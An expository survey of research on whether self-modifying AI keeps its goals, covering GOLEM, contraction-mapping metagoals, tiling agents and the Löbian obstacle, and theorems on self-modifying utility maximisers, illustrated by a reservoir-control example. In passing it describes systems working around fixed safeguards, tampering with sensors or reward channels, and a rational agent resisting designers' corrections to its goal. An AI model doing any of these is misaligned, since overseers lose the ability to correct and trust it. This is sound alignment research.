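A practical system would take shortcuts, which are much riskier in prediction than in search. If the searcher tries only a few thousand candidates, the system may miss a better program, but its goal is not at risk. A predictor that samples 1,000 possible futures, however, has a 90% chance of missing an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000, and that outcome may be the one in which the new program disables the tester.

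Goertzel conjectured that high intelligence on realistic hardware must be partly unpredictable. He cited neuroscience, his own design work and his theoretical work on GOLEM in support, but did not spell out an argument. The conjecture matters here because GOLEM relies on predicting what each candidate program will do to the architecture. If the conjecture is right, a predictor that runs on realistic hardware will be least reliable about the most intelligent programs, which are the ones most worth installing.

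In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, and instead looked for ways to make Friendliness more likely.

### Metagoals and the contraction theorem

By December 2024, Goertzel had come to doubt that making part of a system unchangeable would work for AGI at or above the human level. His paper on metagoals lists this among several common proposals he doubts, along with having one AI guard another's goals. GOLEM's goal evaluator fits both descriptions. He expects the adaptable parts of a system to find ways around the fixed ones, and he notes that a system could ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AIs to change what it cannot change itself. He also doubts that an exact copy of any human set of goals would be coherent.

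He calls this a strong feeling and doesn't argue it at length. It is a fair criticism of the assumption that nobody tampers with the hardware, but less fair to the rest of GOLEM, which is supposed to choose operating programs that would not *try* to get around the fixed parts.

The new proposal makes goal stability one of the system's own aims, through the metagoal that limits each change of goal to a fraction c of the previous change. To argue that this works, Goertzel returned to an idea from 2008 and treated self-modification as a map F that the system applies repeatedly. His F acts on probability distributions over complete states of the system, but the mathematics is easier to follow if F takes the goal before a modification to the goal after it.

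The *contraction mapping theorem* concerns maps that bring points closer together. Suppose that goals form a complete metric space, which means that d behaves like an ordinary distance and that every sequence of goals that settles down has a limit among the goals. Suppose also that some number c below 1 satisfies

$$d(F(x),F(y)) \le c\,d(x,y) \quad\text{for all goals } x \text{ and } y$$

Then there is exactly one goal g* that F leaves unchanged, and repeated modification leads towards g* from any starting goal.

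Goertzel does not work out how far g* can be from the initial goal g₀, but the answer takes only two steps. Going from g₀ to g* by way of F(g₀) can't be shorter than going directly, and F(g*) is the same as g*, so

$$d(g_0,g^*) \le d(g_0,F(g_0)) + d(F(g_0),F(g^*)) \le d(g_0,F(g_0)) + c\,d(g_0,g^*)$$

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − c gives

$$d(g_0,g^*) \le \frac{d(g_0,F(g_0))}{1-c}$$

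This is the same limit that the metagoal sets on the sum of all changes, so it also applies to every goal on the way. If the first modification moves the goal by 0.05, the limits are these:

| c | Greatest possible drift | Modifications to cover half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 69 |

The last column shows the case where every step is as long as the theorem allows and all steps go in the same direction. This happens with the contraction F(x) = 0.99x + 0.05, which, applied repeatedly, moves a goal from 0 to a limit of 5.

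In the reservoir program, the weight on flood safety starts at 0.7 and can only lie between 0 and 1, so a drift limit of 5 rules out nothing. A limit of 0.5 allows the weight to fall to 0.2, but once the weight is below 0.5, the program never releases water to prevent a flood, however high the risk. With c = 0.9, the weight can fall below 0.5 in five modifications. Guaranteeing a drift of at most 0.05 would require a first step no larger than 0.005 with c = 0.9, or 0.0005 with c = 0.99.

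So convergence does not by itself keep a goal near its starting point. A self-modification process that preserved every goal perfectly would not be a contraction, because it would leave the distance between any two goals unchanged, making c equal to 1. A contraction preserves a goal exactly only if that goal is g*.

### Friction without a spring

The metagoal also does not make F a contraction. Two systems could start with goals at 0 and 1 on a line and each move away from the other, with a first step of 0.05 and every later step 0.9 times as long as the last. Both obey the metagoal perfectly, yet their goals approach −0.5 and 1.5, twice as far apart as they began. The metagoal doesn't bring different systems to the same goal, but it does limit how far each moves from its own starting point, which is the useful part for Goertzel's original question.

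The random disturbances that Goertzel expects would break that limit, because the metagoal compares each change only with the previous change, never with the initial goal. If disturbances keep moving the goal by 0.001 per modification in random directions, it will typically be about 0.05 from its starting point after 2,500 modifications and about 1 away after a million. Goertzel concludes that the goal will only tremble slightly, comparing the system to a damped oscillator in a noisy environment, such as a weight on a spring that someone keeps jostling. The comparison fails because the spring pulls the weight back toward one place, whereas the metagoal only slows the goal's movement, as friction does.

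Goertzel also describes a looser metagoal, called *moderated goal evolution*, that lets the goal change by up to some amount k in each period. This limits how fast the goal can drift but not how far, so with k = 0.001 a week, it could be 0.05 from where it started within a year. He supports this version with Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists under other conditions but does not show how to find it. Searching for an approximate one is "fairly computationally intractable" in general, so he thinks the approach suits minds with far more computing power than the first AGIs will have.

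A designer could add the missing spring by storing the original weight and moving the current one a tenth of the way back to it at each modification:

$$F(w) = w + 0.1\,(0.7 - w) = 0.9w + 0.07$$

This map has c = 0.9, and its fixed point is the original weight, 0.7. If no disturbance exceeds 0.001, the weight will never be more than 0.01 from that value. But the stored number and the repair rule have to survive every modification, so the designer still has to protect part of the system from change.

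In his 2026 framework, Goertzel tries to avoid relying on a single protected copy of the goal by spreading it through the system's memories. He still wants a checkpoint for deliberate changes, because approving one that is too large could destroy the goal and everything it could be restored from. He also wants the repair process to have a guaranteed minimum of resources, since an adversary could otherwise destroy a goal by cutting off the resources needed to repair it. These safeguards must also last, so the framework still needs some protection, though less than GOLEM.

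### What could show that c is below 1

We can read c directly from a formula like the one above, but for a real system, F includes everything the system learns and everything its environment does to it, which nobody can write down. Goertzel suggests an experiment in which researchers would copy the system into a sandbox, delete the explicit statement of a goal, erase memories that support it or cut its links to action, and then measure how quickly the goal recovers. They would hold back some kinds of damage to check whether the results also predict recovery from those. In 2026 he had the theory and a plan for building the test but had not yet run the experiments.

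Such tests can show that a system is not a contraction, but they can't prove that it is one, because the theorem requires the inequality to hold for every pair of goals. If the highest ratio in a thousand trials is 0.9, c is at least 0.9, but an untested pair could have a much higher ratio.

The 2024 paper requires only contraction on average, which is easier to estimate but allows rare disasters. Suppose a modification multiplies the distance between two goals by 0.9 in 999 cases out of 1,000, and by 50 in the remaining case. The average factor is about 0.95, which satisfies the condition. Over a million modifications, the distance would still grow fiftyfold about a thousand times. Goertzel includes rare catastrophic events among seven ways his argument could fail. He also warns that a system may devote too little effort to the metagoal, or may gradually work around it as it learns.

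The result also depends on what the researchers measure. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers replaced an AI agent's description of itself for a period, then restored the original. Measuring distance by the description alone would have shown a perfect recovery, but the agent's behaviour still partly followed the replacement. The experiment used one family of models and a short set of hand-made tasks, so it can't show how common the problem is, but the same mismatch could go unnoticed in any test that checks a stored goal and not the system's behaviour.

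Even a good estimate of c applies only to the version that the researchers tested. The next modification may change the repair process, and therefore F. A proof in advance would have to show that each version will build only successors whose own changes still contract, even when those successors reason better than the version that approves them.

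## Tiling agents: why a reasoner cannot simply trust its successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a simple setting, where an agent that acts only on proofs considers building a successor much like itself. They called an agent *tiling* if it approves such successors, so that its design and goals repeat from version to version like tiles on a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that released their draft paper, Yudkowsky conceded that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared the model to a chess player with infinite computing power, which nobody can build. He argued that anyone who can't describe such a player is too confused about chess to build one with limited power.

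### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose the reservoir program uses a formal system T, whose axioms describe the gates, the river and the program's own code. Let S(a) be the statement that action a will not lead to a flood in the valley. The program takes action a only after proving S(a) in T. Otherwise it does nothing, which we assume is harmless.

One possible action is to install a successor that searches for proofs faster but follows the same rule with the same T. Installing it is safe if everything it will do is safe.

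The program can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it would need to know the weather on every future day and find every proof that the successor will find. If it could do that, it would have little need for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt the *Vingean principle*, that a parent must be able to approve a successor without working out exactly what it will do. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who noticed that authors can't work out what a character much smarter than themselves would do. In *New report* (2015), MIRI released a study by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of this kind of reasoning, which they call *Vingean reflection*.

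The parent can still establish general facts from the successor's code, such as that the gate motors run only after the checker has accepted a proof. It would then like to argue as follows:

1. The successor takes action a only if T proves S(a).
2. If T proves S(a), then S(a) is true.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes is safe.

Line 1 follows from the code. T can't prove line 2 about itself unless it can already prove the conclusion without line 2. This is true even though line 2 seems just as harmless as line 1, since the designers would have chosen another system if they didn't trust T.

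### Löb's theorem

Proofs are strings of symbols, so a number can encode each of them, and a system that can do arithmetic can therefore make statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for the statement, in the language of T, that some number encodes a proof of φ in T. Write T ⊢ φ for the fact that T proves φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives for the standard axioms of arithmetic:

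$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

In words, if T can prove that φ is true if φ is provable in T, then T can prove φ. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system could assert of every statement, including those it will never prove, that the statement is true if the system can prove it.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent, within T, to "if L is provable, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The argument then goes like this:

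1. Suppose that T proves L. Then it also proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L.
2. It also proves □L, since checking a proof is a calculation that T can carry out.
3. From these two statements it proves φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable. T can follow this argument too, which means that it proves □L → □φ.
4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L without supposing anything.
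6. T can check that proof and so proves □L. Together with step 4, this gives φ.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A system that proves its own consistency proves that 0 = 1.

### The obstacle

For the parent to use line 2, T must prove □S(a) → S(a) for every action a the successor might consider, including opening every gate at the height of a storm. By Löb's theorem, T then proves S(a) for all of them, so it certifies even the worst action as safe. If T is sound, it can prove line 2 only for actions it can already prove safe directly. The parent would have to determine in advance whether each action is safe, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*, and it applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent.

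The obstacle has harmless exceptions. If a mechanical stop makes every gate setting safe, T can prove S(a) for all actions, and the program can approve any successor that controls only the gates. If the successor accepts only proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, the program can in principle examine every one of them. But with 50 different symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ such strings, and examining them all amounts to foreseeing everything the successor could do. Levine lists as a related open question how long the proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem must be if the premise has a proof of k symbols. The answer would help show how the obstacle affects agents that can search only for short proofs.

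The Löbian obstacle limits what the program can prove, but its designers can work in a stronger system, consisting of T and the assumption that everything T proves is true. In that system, they can easily show that the program will never take an unsafe action, including installing an unsafe successor. The obstacle therefore does not rule out the proof that Goertzel asked about. However, the program might be safe because it rejects nearly every successor worth having, which is the objection Fallenstein and Soares raised against the Gödel machine.

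### A chain of weaker systems

One formal system *trusts* another if it can prove that whatever the other proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents a useful system from trusting itself, but not from trusting a weaker system. The simplest escape uses this to build a ladder. Let T₀ be the usual axioms of set theory, on which nearly all of mathematics rests, and give each further system an axiom of trust in the one below:

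$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \text{"whatever } T_n \text{ proves is true"}$$

An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. Line 2 now reads "if T₉ proves S(a), then S(a) is true", which is an axiom of T₁₀. The successor can approve another that uses T₈, and the original agent can accept that choice because the successor will make it only after a proof in T₉. After ten rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't use this argument to approve another successor.

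A designer could start at level one billion instead of ten, because the axioms follow a pattern that a short program can generate, but the levels would still run out. Starting at an infinite level that trusts all the finite ones doesn't remove the limit either, because the first successor must get some definite finite level and each later successor a lower one.

The loss of mathematical strength is harder to accept, because each successor is supposed to be an improvement. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. If T₀ is ordinary arithmetic instead of set theory, it can prove this for monsters of any given height but not for all heights at once, which T₁ can do. An agent that moves from T₁ to T₀ can therefore no longer prove the general theorem, even if the new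 version runs a thousand times faster.

### Chains that go up, and a number nobody knows

If each system in a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … trusted the next, an agent could rewrite itself endlessly. But the simplest version of this sequence fails. Its systems have the same axioms except for their index, so T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof gives a T₁ proof. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it then also trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

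Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this with a ladder on which Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger system, such as set theory. T₀ can check this condition for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers, so it can't shift its proofs upward in general. But T₀ also proves that the condition fails for *some* number, and hence that set theory contradicts itself, which hardly any mathematician believes. An agent that believes this would be a poor choice to run a reservoir.

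Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each can prove that the next is right about claims of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for each ℓ. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", and "the valley is dry on day ℓ" would also work. They extend the method to agents that maximise a sum of future rewards, as long as later rewards count for less and less, because a finite number of days then settles each comparison to within a shrinking margin. This seems the most useful of the partial solutions for a goal like flood safety. However, it does not cover claims that something will eventually happen, such as "the reservoir will one day be full again", and each successor still has to use a different system from its parent.

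In *parametric polymorphism*, parent and successor use the same system. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for any value of a parameter. Here the parameter is κ, a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. The system trusts itself, but loses one unit of κ each time it does so:

$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \big(\Box\varphi \to \varphi[\kappa - 1]\big)$$

Here φ[κ − 1] is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose that on Monday the reservoir program must prove that its next action keeps the valley dry for κ days. It considers handing over on Tuesday to a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will act only on a proof that the valley stays dry for κ days from Tuesday. The original program may conclude from that proof only that the valley stays dry for κ − 1 days from Tuesday. That period ends κ days from Monday, so the original program can approve the successor.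 The successor can approve its own successor on Wednesday in the same way, and so on without end.

This system is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axiom is trivially true, and if the axiom holds for one value of κ, it also holds for the next. The program's proofs are therefore valid for every value of κ, and people who know this can conclude that the valley will stay dry for any length of time they choose. The program can't conclude this, because it can't prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ is 0, its guarantee doesn't even extend to tomorrow. Like the other constructions, this one shows that tiling is mathematically possible, but it is hard to say what an agent would mean by believing it.

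### The procrastination paradox

A system that trusts its successors too much can fail in the opposite way. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or wait. Pressing is worth 1, and the agent will press unless it proves that waiting is worth at least as much.

Suppose the agent can use line 2 for its own system. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is just as good. It also reasons that whatever the system proves is true, so the button will get pressed either way. So the agent waits. It is in the same position every day after that, so it never presses the button. Waiting was worth nothing, so the system has proved something false.

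The argument works only for a goal without a deadline. If pressing the button lost 1% of its value each day, waiting could be worth at most 0.99, and a sound system would never prove that it was worth 1. Without line 2, the agent can't prove that waiting is good enough, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as how ordinary set theory solves the procrastination paradox. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to make sure that the paradox doesn't come back. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the two dangers in this line of research as inconsistency and conservatism.

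Circular reasoning of this kind can also lead to a good outcome. Levine discusses FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but by Löb's theorem each finds the proof and both cooperate. A FairBot acts when it finds its proof, whereas the procrastinating agent in the button example takes its proof as a reason not to act.

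### Probabilities instead of proofs

A realistic agent would be uncertain about most things, including its own reliability. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can give a probability of 99.9% to "if I come to believe this, it's true" without having to believe everything. This removes the obstacle in its original form, but Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles.

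In the August 2013 MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein doubted that probabilities would solve the problem, because similar paradoxes of self-reference affect simple probabilistic systems. For example, Fallenstein found that an early design by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

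Another difficulty is that selected evidence can mislead even when all of it is true. Fallenstein and Soares divide their agent into a *suggester*, which may be clever and untrustworthy, and a *verifier*, which checks the suggester's proof that an action is at least as good as some fallback, such as doing nothing. Their design avoids the difficulty by relying on proofs, since a valid proof stays valid whatever else the verifier learns. If the verifier relied on evidence instead, a suggester that wanted the gates shut could report eight dry Octobers and omit the twelve wet ones, and the verifier would find every report correct. Yudkowsky considered this a basic reason the design does not carry over to agents that weigh probabilities, and his draft left the problem open.

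*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine describes it as a stock market in which each statement has a price between 0 and 1 that changes from day to day, while a slow process keeps proving new theorems. The prices must not allow unlimited profits for any trader who works in a reasonable time and risks only a limited amount.

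This condition gives the method a form of self-trust. If a statement's price today were regularly lower than today's forecast of its price next month, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. In the long run, then, today's prices, which represent the method's beliefs, must agree with its forecasts of later prices. This doesn't require a proof that the later prices will be right, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

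But the guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that early prices can be almost anything, which is a problem for a program whose first rewrites may matter most. An agent that trusts its future beliefs also needs a reason to trust its future actions, because those depend on its decision rule as well. The decision rule they favour has to consider every belief state the agent might be in. But a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements on any given day, and a full description of a later day's prices is far too long to be one of them. They describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this size problem, but other problems remain.

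### Tiling results since 2025

Demski and colleagues define one version of an agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They then look for decision rules under which an agent trusts its later versions.

Common decision rules fail this test, as counterfactual mugging shows. In this example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the agent receives $100, but only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Knowing this beforehand, it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict by choosing the action that the agent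 would have wanted to commit to in advance.

The tiling theorem is almost trivial for a version of this theory that chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does, any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. But a powerful agent can't work out its response to every situation beforehand, so this result does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

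Their main theorem concerns a version that decides one situation at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. Under five assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumptions are demanding:

- The world rewards the agent for what it does and not for how it thinks. A council that offered a new spillway in return for a change in the program's stored weight, and wouldn't accept the same behaviour without that change, would violate this.
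- Each self-modification changes the response to only one situation and can't set off further self-modifications.
- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule.
- Its choices in different situations do not need more coordination than the rule provides.
- It can estimate how good its best choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

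The theorem also concerns only the agent's expectations. It rules out that the agent prefers to modify itself, but an agent that expects to do equally well either way might still do so, and an agent with false beliefs might expect the wrong outcome.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the last of these assumptions. If the other assumptions hold and the agent's estimate of its best choice is off by at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the best alternative by more than the same ε. Under further conditions, the agent learns from experience, and its errors average out to zero over time.

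However, an agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making grave errors, provided they become rare enough, such as one in round 10, another in round 100, another in round 1,000 and so on. For most decisions this would be an excellent record, but a single bad self-modification may be permanent. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences. One variant in the follow-up drops some of the structural conditions and instead requires the agent to explore. Exploration is a sensible way to learn about gate settings, but it is dangerous if it includes trying out new goals.

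### Do real agents need any of this?

People trust their future selves enough to decide, for example, to study law without first proving that they will keep their values as lawyers. In the MIRI interview, Luke Muehlhauser put this objection to Fallenstein by imagining a man who feels sure that, with enough time to think about each step, he could modify himself many times and keep his goals.

Fallenstein answered that human changes are small. People may take up or abandon environmentalism, but they don't come to feel a moral duty to make all everyday tools triangular. A self-improving AI could change far more of its design than evolution has changed in human brains over the last five million years. Muehlhauser added that his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to a scientific worldview left his brain's basic learning mechanisms unchanged. People's values also change quite often, so people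 are a doubtful model of goal preservation.

Fallenstein's main reply was that the obstacle matters when the goal is very high confidence over billions of changes. A person who wanted that much confidence would also have to prove theorems and have a computer check them.

This standard can be relaxed a little. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested using a martingale, a type of random process whose failures can be tied together so that they do not accumulate over time. Only the total risk matters, so a system could accept a 0.5% risk on its first rewrite and halve the risk with each later one, keeping the total below 1%. Fallenstein accepted the idea but pointed out that nearly all the steps would still need extreme confidence. Experiments could not provide that confidence, because nobody can test in advance how a rewrite will turn out once the system is vastly more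 capable.

Another objection, from a reader of Yudkowsky's post, was that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on this one would almost certainly be irrelevant. The reader thought Yudkowsky could as well have used the Chinese economy as a model, since it also improves itself. The reply was that a paper on an economy that builds another economy with the same underlying values would be interesting too, and that any precise model helps people say what is missing from it. This is a fair defence of the research, but it leaves open whether the Löbian obstacle will affect any machine people actually build.

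A comment on *seeking collaborators*, an invitation to join Demski's research on tiling, suggests avoiding much of the difficulty by keeping a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while everything below it becomes more powerful. The designers would vouch for the fixed part from outside, as they can for T. But, as in GOLEM, the fixed part can't improve, and the rest of the system must not find a way around it.

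### What the model assumes about the world

The model is most convincing for a program that reasons about code on a computer chip. Yudkowsky said that formal logic fits most other environments poorly. His draft with Herreshoff also covers deterministic but partly unknown worlds and includes what he called a "very crude" extension to worlds that involve chance.

Fallenstein and Soares allow for chance by giving their agent a function for the expected utility of each action. This function contains nearly everything the agent knows about the world. The agent needs a precise definition of the function but need not be able to compute it. To approve a successor, the agent must also be able to prove two things about its environment. The first is that the new version's fallback will do at least as well as the old one's. The second is that the action will install the successor, except for a known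 probability that the program stops controlling its own behaviour, for example because lightning strikes the computer. The agent must also know how good or bad that outcome would be.

Fallenstein expected a practical system to prove theorems about how its code would run on ideal hardware, or on hardware with a known limit on errors, and then use probabilities and error correction to deal with real machines. It would not use logic to reason about everyday objects such as chairs. When Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly, Fallenstein replied that future AIs should be able to prove theorems about all their own parts, since they would be smarter than people and wouldn't tire of long chains of boring lemmas. Levine's survey describes AI systems that now take part in mathematical discovery and often produce machine-checkable proofs, so writing proofs looks much less daunting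 than it did in 2013.

As with the Gödel machine, a better prover does not correct a false axiom. If an axiom about the weather is false, the river may still flood the valley even if every proof from the first version to the last is valid.

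## Utility maximisers that can rewrite their own goals

An agent may also keep its goal because it has a reason to, even if no one can prove that it will. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that nearly every sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will protect its goal, because a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. Schmidhuber had relied on the same reasoning for the Gödel machine.

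Steve Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in March 2008, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is the transcript. In one example, an agent that loves books would work against its original goal if an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them. Like Goertzel later, Omohundro doubted that engineers could prevent self-modification with barriers, because a system could get around them, for instance by building a second machine to run the changed program. If he was right, it matters a great deal whether the system would *choose* to keep its goal.

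Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by rewarding the agent for the time that the copy is set to zero. The function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. And in a conflict, an agent might gain by adopting a real desire for revenge and showing it to its opponent, who would then be less likely to attack. The council's offer of a spillway is similar because it also rewards a visible change of goal.

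### Three ways to value the future

The informal argument assumes that an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that this is a design choice and that other choices lead to very different behaviour.

In their model, an agent's action at each step has two parts: one affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The environment then responds with an observation. In a variant, the agent instead selects its next *policy*, the rule that turns everything it has observed so far into an action. The agent can make any modification at any time, which overstates what a real system could do.

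Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent gives less weight to later steps by multiplying the utility k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The total therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep making the decisions. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function but takes into account that the modified version will make the decisions.

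Suppose the reservoir program can keep its goal for good or replace it tonight with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Measured by the original goal, it earns 0.9 a day if it keeps that goal but only 0.2 a day if it switches, because it would then have no reason to move the gates. The gates do the same thing today either way, and γ is 0.9.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
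|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Either |
| Realistic | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic program predicts that it will score future days as perfect whatever happens to the valley. The ignorant program predicts that it will run the gates as well as ever, so it rates the two actions equally and may pick the bad one by accident. Only the realistic program predicts that the gates will stop moving.

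### The theorems

Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. Switching to a utility function that is 1 everywhere is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might change itself in any way, including by damaging its own circuits.

The theorem for realistic agents is the one that bears on Goertzel's question. Write Q₁(h, a) for the total utility that the agent can expect if it takes action a after history h, as scored by its *first* utility function. If the first policy π₁ is optimal, then every later policy π_t satisfies

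$$Q_1\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

for every history h that the agent's own choices can lead to. In other words, the thousandth version's actions are worth exactly as much to the original goal as the first version's would have been.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the present version acts optimally by the original goal and considers a successor that would act worse after some observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so installing that successor would give a lower expected total utility than keeping the present policy. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it. The next version also acts optimally, and the same argument applies to it.

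Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This is a weak assurance, because it also holds for ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that ruin them. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, so it holds even if the agent breaks ties at random.

If we measure distance by expected loss under the original goal, this is Goertzel's theorem with d and δ both equal to zero. The program may still change its stored goal, for example by doubling all its scores, as long as its behaviour is equally good. A successor may also act badly in situations that the agent's own choices never lead to. If a hardware fault opened the gates once, the theorem would not cover what the program did next.

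### What the theorem takes for granted

The agent must optimise perfectly. With only two gate settings and two kinds of weather a day, a year has about 10²²⁰ possible histories, and the agent has to find the best plan across all of them and every later year. Everitt and colleagues proved that an optimal policy exists, but not that any computer could find it. The design therefore fits Goertzel's exception for AGIs that nobody can build. Perfect optimisation also lets the agent avoid the problem with Löb's theorem, because it doesn't need to trust its successor if it already knows the value of everything the successor will do.

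The agent must also know which actions will modify it and how. A program that installs a routine update without realising that the update changes its goal makes the ignorant agent's mistake, however carefully it optimises. Everitt and colleagues considered it an important next step to replace this perfect foresight with an ability to learn what self-modification does.

A third assumption is that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on how it has changed its own code. This excludes the council's offer and the agent that adopts a desire for revenge. The model also has no memory costs and no utility functions that refer to themselves, so none of Omohundro's exceptions can arise in it. The model also assumes that no one else can change the agent.

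Even under these assumptions, the agent can deceive itself through its observations. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 permanently. A realistic agent would not exploit the bug, because doing so would make it win fewer games. But if its utility function is just the reward that the chess program reports, it may tamper with the chess program instead, leaving its goal intact, as a GOLEM system does when it jams the water gauge.

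Keeping the first goal is not always desirable either. A realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers intended the goal to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually looks wasteful given its current beliefs.

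### Agents that are almost rational

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that an agent that optimises almost perfectly may not stay close to its goal. This makes the theorem less useful, because no real agent optimises perfectly. They kept the same model but gave the agent one of four flaws. For each flaw, they calculated how much of the attainable value the agent could lose from step t onwards, as judged at step t.

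Three of the flaws involve an error of at most ε. The last column of the table uses ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. The maximum attainable utility at this γ is 100.

| Flaw | Greatest loss from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices are worth up to ε less than the best | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.001 at first, 0.04 after a year, 100 after about three years |
| Its utility function is off by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
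| Its probabilities are off by up to ε per step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 18 |

The fourth flaw is a discount factor that is too low. If the right factor is 0.999 and the agent uses 0.99, it will prefer 69 good days now to an endless run of good days starting on day 70. It can then lose about 87% of the attainable value.

Only the loss from imperfect choices grows with time. Tětek and colleagues proved that this can happen, using an agent with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. With the numbers in the table, the agent takes the good action for 1,146 days, replacing itself each day with the next policy in a prepared sequence. From day 1,147 on, every policy in the sequence takes the bad action. Discounting reduces the loss from that endless failure to less than 0.001 as measured on the first day, so the plan counts as almost optimal, even though it becomes worthless to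 the people living in the valley in the fourth year.

Someone who really cared 1% less about each day further into the future would not object to the floods. But designers often discount the future because long-term planning is too hard to compute, and they would object.

The comparison with an agent that can't modify itself depends on Tětek and colleagues' definition, which requires such an agent to choose within ε of the best in *every* situation, so its loss never exceeds ε. The self-modifying agent meets that standard at the start, but its successors don't have to. If each version could ensure that the next one also meets the standard, the loss would never exceed ε. Yudkowsky wanted this kind of guarantee, renewed from version to version.

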